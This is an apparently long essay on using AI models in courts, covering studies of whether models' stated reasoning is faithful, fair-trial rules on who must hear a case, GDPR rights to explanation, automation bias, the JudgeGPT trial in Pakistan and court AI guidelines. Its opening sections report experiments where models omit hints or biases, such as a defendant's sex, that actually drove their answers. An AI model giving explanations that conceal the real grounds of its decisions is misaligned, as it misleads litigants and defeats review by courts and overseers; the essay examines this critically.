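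On average, models mentioned the hint in 69.7% of these cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. It also varied with the kind of hint. Models mentioned unauthorised access to the answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor's opinion 53.9% of the time and their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. Courts should worry about the last two figures, because judges often go wrong by deferring to an expert or sticking to an earlier view.

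Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer shown to the user. A rough keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, the figures were 93% and zero. A court's published judgment corresponds to the final answer, so the parties would receive the less informative document unless the law also entitled them to the chain of thought.

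These percentages measure honesty only roughly. A second method of scoring the same responses gave an average of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. For the model DeepSeek-R1, Young found 74.8%, while Chen and colleagues, whose design Young followed, had reported 39% in 2025. The difference is probably due in part to Young's more explicit hints. The questions were also exam questions in academic subjects, not legal disputes.

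*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested seven openly available models on four sets of legal tasks. When told to justify a verdict by naming the governing authority, the models named the correct one 66.7% to 100% of the time. The experimenters then kept the facts the same, replaced that authority with an unrelated one, and read the developing verdict from the model's internal states. The verdict changed at most 21.7% of the time on questions about the holdings of American cases, and between 30% and 76.7% of the time on cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court.

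This suggests that the named authority often contributed little to the verdict. Some of the results could have a more innocent explanation, since a good lawyer given the wrong statute might ignore it and reach the right answer from memory. The models were also small by current standards. Still, a judgment that names the right statute is weak evidence that the statute decided the case.

The most encouraging results come from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which instead tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar question. The study used 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and tested eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Other models acted as the observers and made each prediction with and without the explanation. The score is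 (*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*), where *a* is the observers' accuracy without the explanation and *b* is their accuracy with it. This measures the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers, so an explanation that raised accuracy from 70% to 79% would score 30%.

Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to about 37%. They helped 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than a different model's explanations of the same answer, so they seem to contain some information about the model that an outsider lacks. This is good evidence that a model's reasons could inform the public, at least a little. But in 5% to 15% of cases the explanation misled every observer, and the average score on moral dilemmas was only 6%.

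In one of those dilemmas, a car could continue straight ahead and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. An appeal court that had only the first explanation would have reviewed that principle and had no reason to suspect that sex made the difference.

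Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI's own evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, suggested that the model's reasoning was less faithful than its predecessor's in some scenarios. Anthropic has consistently found some unfaithful reasoning in its tests, though less in its more powerful models. No leading developer publishes results from a full set of tests.

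*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research in which reasoning tended to be faithful when a model needed it to perform the task, and other work in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. If the same holds for legal work, a model's reasons would be most trustworthy in complicated disputes and least trustworthy in routine ones, which governments are most eager to automate.

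### Judges' unstated reasons

People rationalise too, and *Judge AI* (2026) offers some evidence of this. It builds on an experiment in which the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn asked judges to decide a mock appeal in a war crimes case and briefly explain their decisions. The experimenters varied both the relevant precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Sympathy affected the judges' decisions, whereas law students and a GPT model given the same appeal responded only to precedent. Yet no judge's explanation mentioned sympathy, and in three instances a judge's decision did not match the stated reasons. There were only 31 judges, so the exact rate means little, but on this task the model's explanations accurately left out sympathy, while the judges' explanations left out something that had affected their decisions.

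The reply works well against anyone who would disqualify models because their reasons might not be the real ones. Applied evenly, that test would also disqualify human judges and juries. But the reply does not show that hidden grounds are equally worrying in humans and models. Judges have different prejudices, which an appeal or a panel of several judges can sometimes offset, whereas a single model might apply the same hidden ground in every case in the country. On the other hand, a hidden ground is easier to find in a model. Researchers discovered the role of sex in the driving dilemma by changing the facts and asking the model again, whereas a judge cannot decide the same case afresh with no memory of the first attempt.

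### A right to the real explanation

EU data protection law already requires explanations of automated decisions to be close to faithful. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a bad risk. When she asked how the assessment worked, the credit firm replied that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit, which contradicted the decision.

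Under the GDPR, people subject to a solely automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice held that this entitles them to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The main purpose of this right is to let them contest the decision, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. A firm cannot satisfy the duty by handing over an algorithm or describing every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also cannot plead that the system is too complex to explain.

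Those words create a difficulty for anyone who deploys a language model. When asked to explain itself, the model produces concise and intelligible text, but the experiments give no assurance that the text describes what the model did. As an alternative, the Court suggested telling the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. An operator could find this out by rerunning the case with different facts, without relying on the model's account of itself. This is practical for a credit score with a dozen inputs, but harder for a court file of several hundred pages, where there are too many possible changes to try and several facts may matter only in combination.

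A firm that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must still show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access in such cases, but the Court held that EU law does not allow it. A ministry that bought an automated decision system from a private supplier therefore could not refuse an explanation on the basis of the supplier's secrecy alone.

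## Whether the one who decides must have heard the case

Someone who never saw the witnesses can still write a clear and honest judgment, but fair trial law also has two rules on how a case must be heard. Immediacy requires the judge who decides a criminal case to have heard its evidence directly, so reading the full transcript may not be enough. The duty of proper examination is wider, and requires any tribunal to consider the submissions, arguments and evidence that the parties put before it. A judge who sits through the whole trial without listening breaches this duty.

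### Three cases of absent judges

Vasile Cutean ran a Romanian government office that dealt with veterans of the December 1989 revolution. Prosecutors alleged that, after the government dismissed him, he approved about €75,000 of public money for an association he also headed. Because he was then a member of parliament, the case began in Romania's highest court, where judges heard him and the witnesses in 2006 and 2007. When his term ended, the case moved to a district court, where a single judge convicted him in 2009 and sentenced him to five years in prison. That judge had listened to the closing arguments and had transcripts of the testimony, but neither that judge nor the judges who dismissed his appeals had heard Cutean or any witness give evidence.

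In *Cutean v. Romania* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to a fair trial where none of the judges who had heard the evidence remained on the case. The Court accepted that a judge sometimes has to be replaced during a trial, and that the new judge can then rely on transcripts if nobody disputes the witness's credibility, or can recall the important witnesses. But Cutean disputed the credibility of three witnesses, and the judge also had to decide what Cutean had intended. The Court saw no sign of bias or of an improper motive for the change, yet it held that the transcripts could not make up for the lack of a direct hearing.

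In *Cerovšek and Božičnik v. Slovenia* (2017), the judge who heard the evidence decided the cases, but other judges gave the reasons. Two men stood trial separately for stealing timber. Judge A.K. heard the witnesses, convicted both men in the summer of 2007 and gave them suspended prison sentences. Both announced that they would appeal, which obliged her to write her grounds within thirty days. She retired without doing so, and the files went missing. Three years later, two judges who had taken no part in the trials wrote the grounds from reconstructed files, including explanations of why some of the witnesses were not believable.

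Slovenia's Supreme Court saw little harm in this, reasoning that only the verdict affected the men's rights and that unconvincing grounds would improve their chances on appeal. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed. It said that grounds others wrote years later, without any input from A.K., could not have kept her from deciding arbitrarily. Her impression of the witnesses must also have mattered to the verdicts, and only she could describe it. The Court added that even if her retirement had been a good excuse, only a retrial would have cured the defect.

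In the third case, a woman convicted of aiding and abetting fraud complained that the president of Romania's High Court had signed the judgment without having sat in the case. The president had signed for a judge who retired just after the deliberations. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation, according to its own summary, reprinted in LawEuro's *Iancu v. Romania* (2021). The judges who examined the evidence had already made the decision. An assistant judge who had attended the hearings and deliberations drafted the grounds, as national law allowed, and the president noted by hand that she was signing for her colleague.

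*Iancu* is the weakest precedent of the three. In its seminar paper on technology, the Registry of the European Court of Human Rights notes that the judges left open whether immediacy was relevant to the complaint.

### Reasons drafted by a model

A court that announced a verdict and then had a model write the grounds from the file would repeat the Slovenian mistake. Writing the grounds better would not correct it. The Slovenian appeal court had already found the substitute judges' grounds clear and reasonable, and a model could write equally clear grounds for an acquittal.

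*Iancu* suggests a safer arrangement, in which the judges who heard the case decide it, tell the drafter their reasons, and check the draft. The assistant judge knew the bench's reasons from being in the room. A model could learn them from a judge's dictated notes or a record of the deliberations. National law authorised the assistant judge to draft judgments, and parliament would have to give a model the same authority. Deliberations are also secret, so the court would need a system that did not pass them to anyone else.

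It is less clear whether a model that decides the case could satisfy immediacy. The Court objects to transcripts because they leave out a witness's demeanour, but a model can process live sound and video. Cutean complained that the records in his case were not verbatim, because the presiding judge had dictated a version of the testimony to the registrar. A model with a full recording would have a much better record of the testimony than the judge who convicted him had.

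Demeanour may also be a less reliable sign of honesty than courts assume. In a 2006 review, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly distinguished lies from truth only about 54% of the time. A better reason for a direct hearing may be that the judge can ask questions and the accused can answer the person who will decide. A model can ask questions too, but it is harder to say whether answering a model would mean as much to the accused. The three judgments do not address this.

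Immediacy can force a court to repeat hearings when a judge leaves. TI Ukraine's *When a Principle Blocks Justice* warns that promoting three judges of Ukraine's anti-corruption court to its appeals chamber could wipe out years of work, because their successors would not have heard the evidence. A model does not retire or get promoted, so it could remain in place throughout a long trial if the court kept the same version running. Updating it partway through would arguably be a change of judge, although the new version could at least replay every hearing.

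### Whether a model can give a case due consideration

The Polish legal scholar Marcin Górski argues in *Why a Human Court?* (2023) that a machine court would fail the duty of proper examination, even though this duty seems easier for a model to meet because it can read everything the parties file. He thinks a model could in principle be independent, because independence means freedom from interference, which technical safeguards could provide. He points out that human judges are also "programmed" by their education, their databases and their prejudices. His objection is that a fair court must give each case "due consideration".

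Górski treats the duty to give arguments due consideration as separate from the duty to give reasons. In *Cupiał v. Poland*, for example, the national courts had neither answered an allegation nor tried to analyse it. He adds that due consideration includes applying the law in the light of present-day attitudes, and he expects courts to interpret the law more boldly when the other branches of government stop working properly. The Strasbourg cases support the duty to analyse arguments, but the idea that courts should compensate for the other branches' failures has more to do with the separation of powers than with what an individual litigant is owed.

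None of these principles mentions a human being. Górski bases his conclusion that courts need human judges on what AI could do in 2023, as he acknowledges with phrases such as "as matters stand". In his abstract, he attributes the need for humans more to the modern understanding of a fair trial than to technical constraints, but his argument depends mostly on those constraints.

His claim about evidence is the most out of date. Górski thought AI was suited to closed sets of data, such as statutes and case law, and not to evidence, which nobody can specify in advance. Current models accept witness statements, contracts and photographs in any form, and can search hundreds of pages for contradictions. These abilities do not prove that models weigh evidence well, and *Cited but Not Consulted* gives some reason to doubt that they do. But Górski concedes that many humans cannot assess evidence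 properly either.

Górski also doubted that AI could follow changes in what society accepts. He gave the example of free speech cases, where courts have to judge whether a critic has gone beyond the "generally accepted limits of exaggeration". Current models are trained on far more public argument than any judge could read, so they can probably estimate those limits fairly well. Górski also feared that AI would judge too formally. The GPT model in *Judge AI* was not swayed by sympathy, which gives this concern some support, although many lawyers would consider that a virtue.

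A model's age may be a bigger problem, because its training stops at a certain date. If a statute kept one version in use for a term of years, the model could look up later events, but its judgments about what people find acceptable would still largely reflect the period before that date.

Górski still doubts whether AI could tell when judges should step in against a dysfunctional government, which he thinks requires almost physically "feeling" political processes. Nobody has a good test for this, and judges themselves disagree about when to intervene. Even if a model's timing were perfect, many people would object to its having the authority to overrule a government.

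Górski would let machine judges decide little more than claims for undisputed invoices. His claims about what machines can do no longer justify such a narrow limit, but the duty he describes still applies to any court that uses a model.

### Deciding with the help of subordinates

A similar problem arose in the United States in 1933, when the Secretary of Agriculture set maximum fees for agents who traded livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The law required a "full hearing". An Acting Secretary had heard the oral argument, but the Secretary made the order, and the agents alleged that he had neither heard nor read the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court held that, if this was true, the agents had not received the hearing the law required, because, as Chief Justice Hughes wrote, "the one who decides must hear".

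Hughes allowed an examiner to take the evidence and subordinates to sift and analyse it, provided that the official who decided then considered it. The Secretary therefore did not have to attend in person, and reading the evidence counts as hearing it under *Morgan*. An official could use a model to organise the record, but could not adopt its recommendation without considering the evidence.

The same litigation later made this rule hard to enforce. A trial court allowed the agents to question the Secretary at length about how he had studied the record and consulted his staff. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court held that he should not have been questioned this way, because courts should not probe an official's mental processes any more than a judge's. It has since allowed such questioning after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. An official who signed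 a model's draft without reading it would breach the 1936 rule, but the 1941 rule would usually prevent challengers from questioning the official to prove it.

Law clerks raise the same difficulty, and judges have used them for more than a century. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Dario Milo (2026) recalls filling the clerk's role in 1999, when he was a trainee assisting Peter Reynolds, a senior lawyer who was arbitrating a commercial dispute. Reynolds told Milo his views and how he wanted the award written. Milo wrote the first draft, and Reynolds restructured it and made substantive changes. The losing company learned of this from Reynolds' detailed bill and asked the courts to review the award.

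South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal sided with Reynolds. It held that the parties had agreed to an assistant who would do substantive work, which could include writing a first draft under the arbitrator's direction. But an assistant must never take over the decision, and the test was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

By that test, clerks do not breach the rule merely by drafting. A clerk who writes up a conclusion the judge has already reached is doing what Milo did. The risk of a breach is greater when the clerk drafts before the judge has decided and the judge, short of time, finds no reason to disagree. If courts tolerate this with clerks, they would need a reason to forbid it with an AI model. The Canadian Judicial Council forbids judges to delegate their decisions to either an assistant or a computer program, however capable.

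One difference is that a clerk works for one judge or a few, whereas thousands of judges could use first drafts from the same model. Any pattern in its drafting would then affect all their judgments.

### The Quebec award

The clearest ruling so far on an arbitrator who apparently delegated to AI is the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026). A care home claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health body for places it had made available but could not fill. The contract required written notice of a dispute within 90 days, but the notice came almost three years after the health body refused to pay. The parties chose an arbitrator from a list of ten. He heard them for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later because the notice was late. The one article and four decisions he cited to support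 his legal reasoning did not exist.

Judge Martin Sheehan annulled the award because the arbitrator had departed from the procedure the parties had agreed on. The parties had chosen the arbitrator, so they were entitled to a decision he had made and reasons he had written. Sheehan also relied on the secrecy of deliberations, warning that an AI tool adds whatever users enter to its database and may disclose it to others. That warning is too sweeping, because a court can run a model on its own machines. Quebec courts may not annul an award for an error of law, and the arbitrator's result was defensible anyway, since Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice clause in a construction case.

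Nobody proved directly that the arbitrator had used AI. The health body argued that the court needed expert evidence, but Sheehan inferred from the invented authorities that the arbitrator had probably delegated his authority and failed to check the result. This inference goes further than the evidence, because the arbitrator might have decided the case himself at the hearing and then carelessly asked a chatbot for authorities to support his decision.

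The parties in this case had grounds to suspect delegation only because the citations were false. An arbitrator who adopted a model's award with genuine citations would probably have escaped notice, so secret delegation will become harder to detect as models improve. Courts could respond by requiring decision makers to keep their prompts and drafts. Milo reports that a US court ordered the disclosure of prompts an expert had used to select documents, but judges, unlike experts, do not expect to be cross-examined about their methods.

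India's Supreme Court condemned every decision that contains an invented authority, but Sheehan did not. An award might stand if the arbitrator had used AI very little or on a minor point. On an ordinary appeal, a decision without legal error might also stand.

Sheehan annulled the award for a breach of the agreed procedure, so his reasoning leaves room for parties to agree to a different one. He also cited the maxim that "he who decides must hear". The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2026), in *AI ethics court overturns arbitration decision*, presents that maxim as the premise of the ruling, but the claimants had withdrawn their argument about the right to be heard.

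### Whether the parties can waive a human decider

The American Arbitration Association already offers such a procedure, an AI arbitrator introduced in November 2025 for low-value construction disputes that need no witnesses. According to Milo, the system summarises the submissions, the parties check the summary, and the system drafts an award that a trained human arbitrator reviews and finalises.

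This avoids several of the problems in the earlier cases. There are no witnesses, so nobody has to judge demeanour. The parties can correct a misunderstanding before it affects the outcome, which litigants can rarely do with a judge. They also know about the AI from the start, unlike the parties in Quebec. But the draft comes before the human arbitrator has formed a view, the reverse of the order in which Reynolds and Milo worked. The arbitrator's independence therefore depends on how carefully they review the draft, and automation bias makes that uncertain.

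The American scheme keeps a human at the end, so it does not settle whether parties could do without one. Milo believes that they can always agree to give AI a larger role if their consent is informed, but some legislatures have restricted that choice. France's code of civil procedure, for example, requires the arbitrator in a domestic arbitration to be a natural person. Where no such rule exists, there is a good case for allowing a machine arbitrator. Two companies may settle a contract dispute on any lawful terms, or let an engineer with no legal training decide it, so it is hard to see why they should not choose an AI model.

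Waiver is more restricted in the courts. The European Court of Human Rights lets people waive some Article 6 rights if they do so unequivocally, with adequate safeguards, and without harming an important public interest. Defendants appear able to waive immediacy, at least in part. In one criminal case where the trial judge had changed, the Court noted that the defence lawyer had declined an offer to rehear the witnesses. But that defendant still had a human judge. Waiving the right to a human judge in a criminal trial would be a much larger step, which Satterthwaite considers impossible.

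Consent also has to be free. Suppose a state offered a model's decision within a week or a judge's in three years. A tenant facing eviction or a worker owed wages might choose the model only because they could not wait that long. If the judge were not a realistic option, the European Court of Human Rights could reasonably treat decision by the model as it treats compulsory sports arbitration.

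## When human approval of a model's output counts as a human decision

Courts that try out AI usually keep a person at the end of the process, as the American Arbitration Association does with its AI arbitrator. That person decides the case, with the AI's help, only if they form their own view and the outcome depends on it. Otherwise they are just signing an outcome that would have been the same if nobody had looked at the file.

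An outsider can't easily tell whether a judge has decided a case or merely approved a model's output, because either way the judge will usually agree with the model. A high rate of agreement therefore proves little. Suppose a model is right in 95 cases out of 100. A judge who studies every file and makes no mistakes will agree with it 95 times, while a judge who approves every output without opening the file will agree 100 times. They differ only in the five cases the model got wrong, and there will be fewer such cases as models improve.

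### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Under 2018 guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, this includes decisions in which human involvement is only a token gesture. An organisation therefore cannot escape the rule just by having an employee click "approve", even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after software flagged them for fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court thought their part was little more than symbolic.

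The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Lawyers call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked how it had scored her, the agency gave her only a general outline. SCHUFA argued that it merely supplied a score and that the lender made the decision.

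The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. As the law firm TLT explains, a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court also worried that treating only the lender as the decision-maker would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain its method and the lender did not know the method, so could not explain it. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note by the law firm Bristows, adds that the CJEU read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

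Under SCHUFA, whether a score counts as a decision depends on how people use it in practice. The bank's staff presumably had the legal power to lend to someone with a bad score, but that made no difference to the ruling. If judges refused bail in almost every case where a risk tool gave a poor score, the tool's output would count as the decision by the same reasoning.

The test has limits. Verfassungsblog (2023), a German blog on constitutional law, points out that the CJEU took its account of how lenders behave from the German court that referred the case. In a dispute about a judge, someone would have to prove such a pattern of behaviour. The test also measures how much a score influences the decision, not how carefully someone reviewed it, so a lender that checked every score and found nearly all of them sound would still be drawing strongly on them. Article 22 does not cover every court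 either. National law can authorise automated decisions if it provides suitable safeguards, and a separate EU directive with a similar rule governs criminal justice authorities.

### What real involvement requires

The 2018 guidelines mention authority, competence and the relevant data. A reviewer also needs enough time and to form their own view, because someone with full formal powers can still defer to the model out of haste or habit.

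People with formal authority to depart from a recommendation may not use it. From 2014, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks were allowed to change the category, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The reasons included lack of time, a belief that the computer was objective, and fear of how supervisors would react. The *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), adopted by the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), address the last of these pressures. Under the guidelines, judges should not have to justify departing from an AI recommendation, and they should be able to opt out of receiving recommendations at all.

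The reviewer also needs the full file. A judge who sees only a model's summary can notice that the summary contradicts itself, but not that it leaves out an email that would have won the case for the defence.

Reading the file takes time that many judges don't have. The Pakistani trial judges in the JudgeGPT experiment decided an average of 115 cases a month and spent 16.2 hours a week on legal research and writing, or about 37 minutes per case. Checking a model's draft properly could easily take all 37 minutes, in which case using the model would save the judge no time.

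Competence means being able to decide the case without the model and knowing how models tend to fail. Training in how models fail is rare. The Alternative Law Forum, an Indian legal organisation, cites a 2024 UNESCO survey in which 44% of the responding judges used ChatGPT or similar tools for work and only 9% had received any training or information about AI.

The best evidence that people should form their own view before seeing a model's output comes from a mock courtroom task. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal, Arrese and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which volunteers judged defendants accused of various crimes, with support from a supposed AI system. Incorrect support made the volunteers less accurate, particularly when they saw it before giving their own judgment. The volunteers were not judges, who might be better at resisting incorrect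 support. But a court could easily take the precaution of having judges record a provisional view before they open the model's output.

### How officials and judges treat machine advice

Automation bias is not uniform. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found that they were no more inclined to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The experiment followed shortly after a scandal over the Dutch authorities' use of an algorithm in childcare benefits, which may have made the participants warier than usual. The result also does not rule out that they trusted both kinds of advice too much.

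An experiment in Wisconsin supports the same conclusion. A judge saw a pretrial risk assessment in randomly selected cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), by Ben-Michael, Greiner, Huang and colleagues, reports that the assessments did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate. The judge still made better decisions than the tool would have made alone, so the judge cannot simply have been copying its recommendations.

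This is reassuring, but only about one judge and a simple scoring tool. A language model can write three persuasive pages on why the defendant should stay in custody, and a judge may find those much harder to resist than a number. CEPEJ shares this concern and advises against designing AI systems for courts to be as persuasive as possible.

### The JudgeGPT trial

The largest experiment with a language model and working judges took place in Pakistan and covered 1,559 judges from 118 courts, roughly half of the country's trial judiciary. It tested JudgeGPT, a chatbot that Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built with the judiciary and describe in *Courts of Tomorrow*. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models and could search about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes, which it cited in footnotes that judges could open.

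The experimenters randomly assigned 1,197 judges to receive JudgeGPT with training in how to use it, which consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures and practical assignments. Another 180 received JudgeGPT with only a general course on technology and law. The control group of 182 took the general course but did not get the tool. Training greatly increased use. Compared with the control group, judges with the specific training logged in about 56 more times and sent about 212 more prompts, while judges who got the tool with only the general course logged in about 10 more times and sent about 25 more prompts.

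Courts with more trained judges closed more cases. In the median district, where about a fifth of the judges had early access and training, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Judges did not report working longer hours. The estimated net saving was about $38.50 for each dollar spent on the tool.

The number of appeals per thousand closed cases fell by less than 1% of the average. Mehmood and colleagues treat this decline as only suggestive, because it is not statistically significant under their strictest corrections. The figure covers appeals within the district courts, and it may take years before anyone knows whether higher courts reverse more of the decisions. People also appeal when they can afford to and can see something wrong, and a litigant who doesn't know that a chatbot drafted the reasons has less cause for suspicion.

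A GPT model compared the quality of judgments that the same judge had written before and after the training, without being told which was which. It rated the later judgment higher in about 59% of comparisons for the trained group and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the model's choices 70.6% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73.0%). This reduces the concern that a GPT model might be biased towards prose that another GPT model had helped to write. Length and readability hardly changed, and there was little sign of new bias about gender or religion. The judges had supplied the judgments as part of their coursework, so the judgments may not be typical.

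The chat logs record what judges asked for, but not whether they opened the footnotes, corrected the answer or pasted it into a judgment, so they don't measure how much judges relied on the answers. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked for information about law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already settled the conclusion and wanted help expressing it. In another fifth, the judge delegated something substantial, such as assessing what the right decision was or writing an order with little input from the judge.

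A fifth of the prompts is a modest number, around 40 per trained judge over roughly nine months. An average judge would have decided about a thousand cases in that time, so even if every such prompt concerned a different case, only about 4% of cases would be involved. But a few judges could have delegated constantly, and a low average does not help the people whose cases they decided.

Over half of the control group also described themselves as frequent users of generative AI in the later survey, so the study did not compare judges with AI to judges without it. To learn whether judges catch a model's mistakes, experimenters would have to plant some and count how many the judges miss, presumably in mock files, since doing this to real litigants would be unethical.

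### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks policies requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong. The promise of oversight also helps governments adopt systems they could not otherwise defend. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on the official who approved the output rather than the people who chose the system.

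A justice ministry could easily buy a sentencing tool with a known error rate and answer every criticism by saying that the judge makes the final decision. The judge, with 37 minutes per case, would then be responsible for errors that only a careful audit could reveal.

Green does not want algorithms to decide alone. Before an agency uses an algorithm, he would require it to justify that use, provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both claims to public, democratic review. By that standard, JudgeGPT would have a good case as a drafting aid, but no evidence yet supports using it to recommend outcomes.

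*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes several roles that a person may play in an automated process besides catching errors, including giving reasons, taking responsibility and treating the people affected with dignity. A judge who rarely catches the model's mistakes might still do some of these, but this only partly answers Green. It's hard to see how someone can take meaningful responsibility for a decision they had no realistic chance of assessing, and a hearing before a judge who will sign whatever the model produces does not treat the person affected with much dignity.

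Judges are also better placed to oversee a model than most of the officials Green has in mind. Unlike the Polish clerks, they have secure jobs, they hear from lawyers on both sides who are paid to find mistakes, and nobody can discipline them for disagreeing with software. Oversight can improve with instruction. The Pakistani judges who took the specific course used JudgeGPT more for improving and summarising text, and less for the open-ended questions on which models are most likely to invent an answer.

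Green's argument applies most strongly to governments that use a human reviewer to excuse a poor system. It gives much less reason to doubt a judge who uses a good tool for limited tasks, so its relevance to courts depends largely on which tasks they allow such tools to do.

### Where court guidance draws the line

Quebec's courts are the strictest. Under the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, judges should not use generative AI if its purpose or effect is to determine the outcome, assess credibility, interpret disputed facts or their relevance, or formulate reasons. The province's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Quebec and municipal courts adopted these common guidelines six months after the newspaper La Presse reported, in March 2026, that a Quebec judge's decision cited cases that did not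 exist. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) reports that this gave the judiciary a sense of urgency.

Press reports describe the guidelines for Quebec judges as letting them use AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written. The French text of the guidelines allows this for a speech, for example, but not for a draft judgment.

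The guidelines allow a purely descriptive summary of a testimony or document, one that reports who said what and in what order. Only the judge may make a normative selection, which picks out what is relevant, decisive or credible. But reducing a day of testimony to two pages means leaving most of it out, which is difficult to do without some idea of what matters. When a model omits a hesitation or a half-retracted answer, it selects for relevance, even if every sentence in the summary is accurate.

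An optional checklist at the end of the guidelines covers whether the judge formed their own analysis before consulting the tool, kept a record of it, and could discard any suggestion without giving a reason. Given what Agudo and colleagues found, these are perhaps the most useful safeguards in the document. But the checklist has no normative force, and the courts describe the guidelines themselves as recommendations.

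In England and Wales, the type of task matters less than what the judge has read. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) says judges "must always read the underlying documents" and are personally responsible for whatever appears in their name. It says AI can be a useful secondary tool if judges follow the guidance, for instance to summarise long texts. It advises against using AI for legal analysis because, it says, current public chatbots do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning. That is no longer true of the best models. The duty to read the documents is better justified, because it would make sense however good the models became.

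CEPEJ reserves decisions, legal reasoning and the assessment of evidence for judges, and treats AI outputs as never binding. But it would let a model write more than Quebec would. In the last stage of a gradual introduction, a model could propose drafts in highly standardised procedures, such as payment orders and small claims with only documentary evidence. A human would still have to analyse the case and approve each draft. Cases involving children, detention or fundamental rights would need full human intervention, with AI limited to technical support.

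The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) were released for consultation in June and were still a draft in late November, according to the newspaper Jagran. They would keep AI "strictly subservient to human judgment" and define a human in the loop as someone who must review and verify the system's output. According to The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026), they would also forbid any outcome reached by algorithm "alone" or "solely" on the basis of AI-generated material. Both words could be evaded in the same way as "solely" in Article 22.

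The Indian draft also undermines its own definition. Regulation 8 requires reasonable care to verify AI output before anyone relies on it, but lets the responsible officer skip this check if the reasons are recorded in writing. An officer who did so would be responsible for the output without having checked it. A month after the draft appeared, the same court ruled that even an iota of invented precedent voids a decision, so a judge who used this exemption would take a considerable risk.

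These differences would affect an ordinary case. Suppose a judge in a small debt claim reads the whole file, decides who should win, asks a model to draft the reasons, and corrects the draft. This would go against Quebec's recommendations. CEPEJ could accept it as part of a pilot. The English guidance discourages this use but does not forbid it. Under the South African and American cases on clerks and subordinates, the judge has decided the case. But the paperwork would look identical if the judge had asked for the draft before deciding and then found no reason to disagree with it.

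### Why a breach is hard to prove or remedy

A litigant who suspects that the judge only signed a model's output has to prove what happened in private. Courts keep their deliberations secret. Webber Wentzel explains that South African courts also presume that judges honour their oath unless there is cogent evidence otherwise. The best evidence would be the judge's drafts and prompts, which the litigant cannot see. In the United States, the 1941 *Morgan* ruling has a similar effect for officials.

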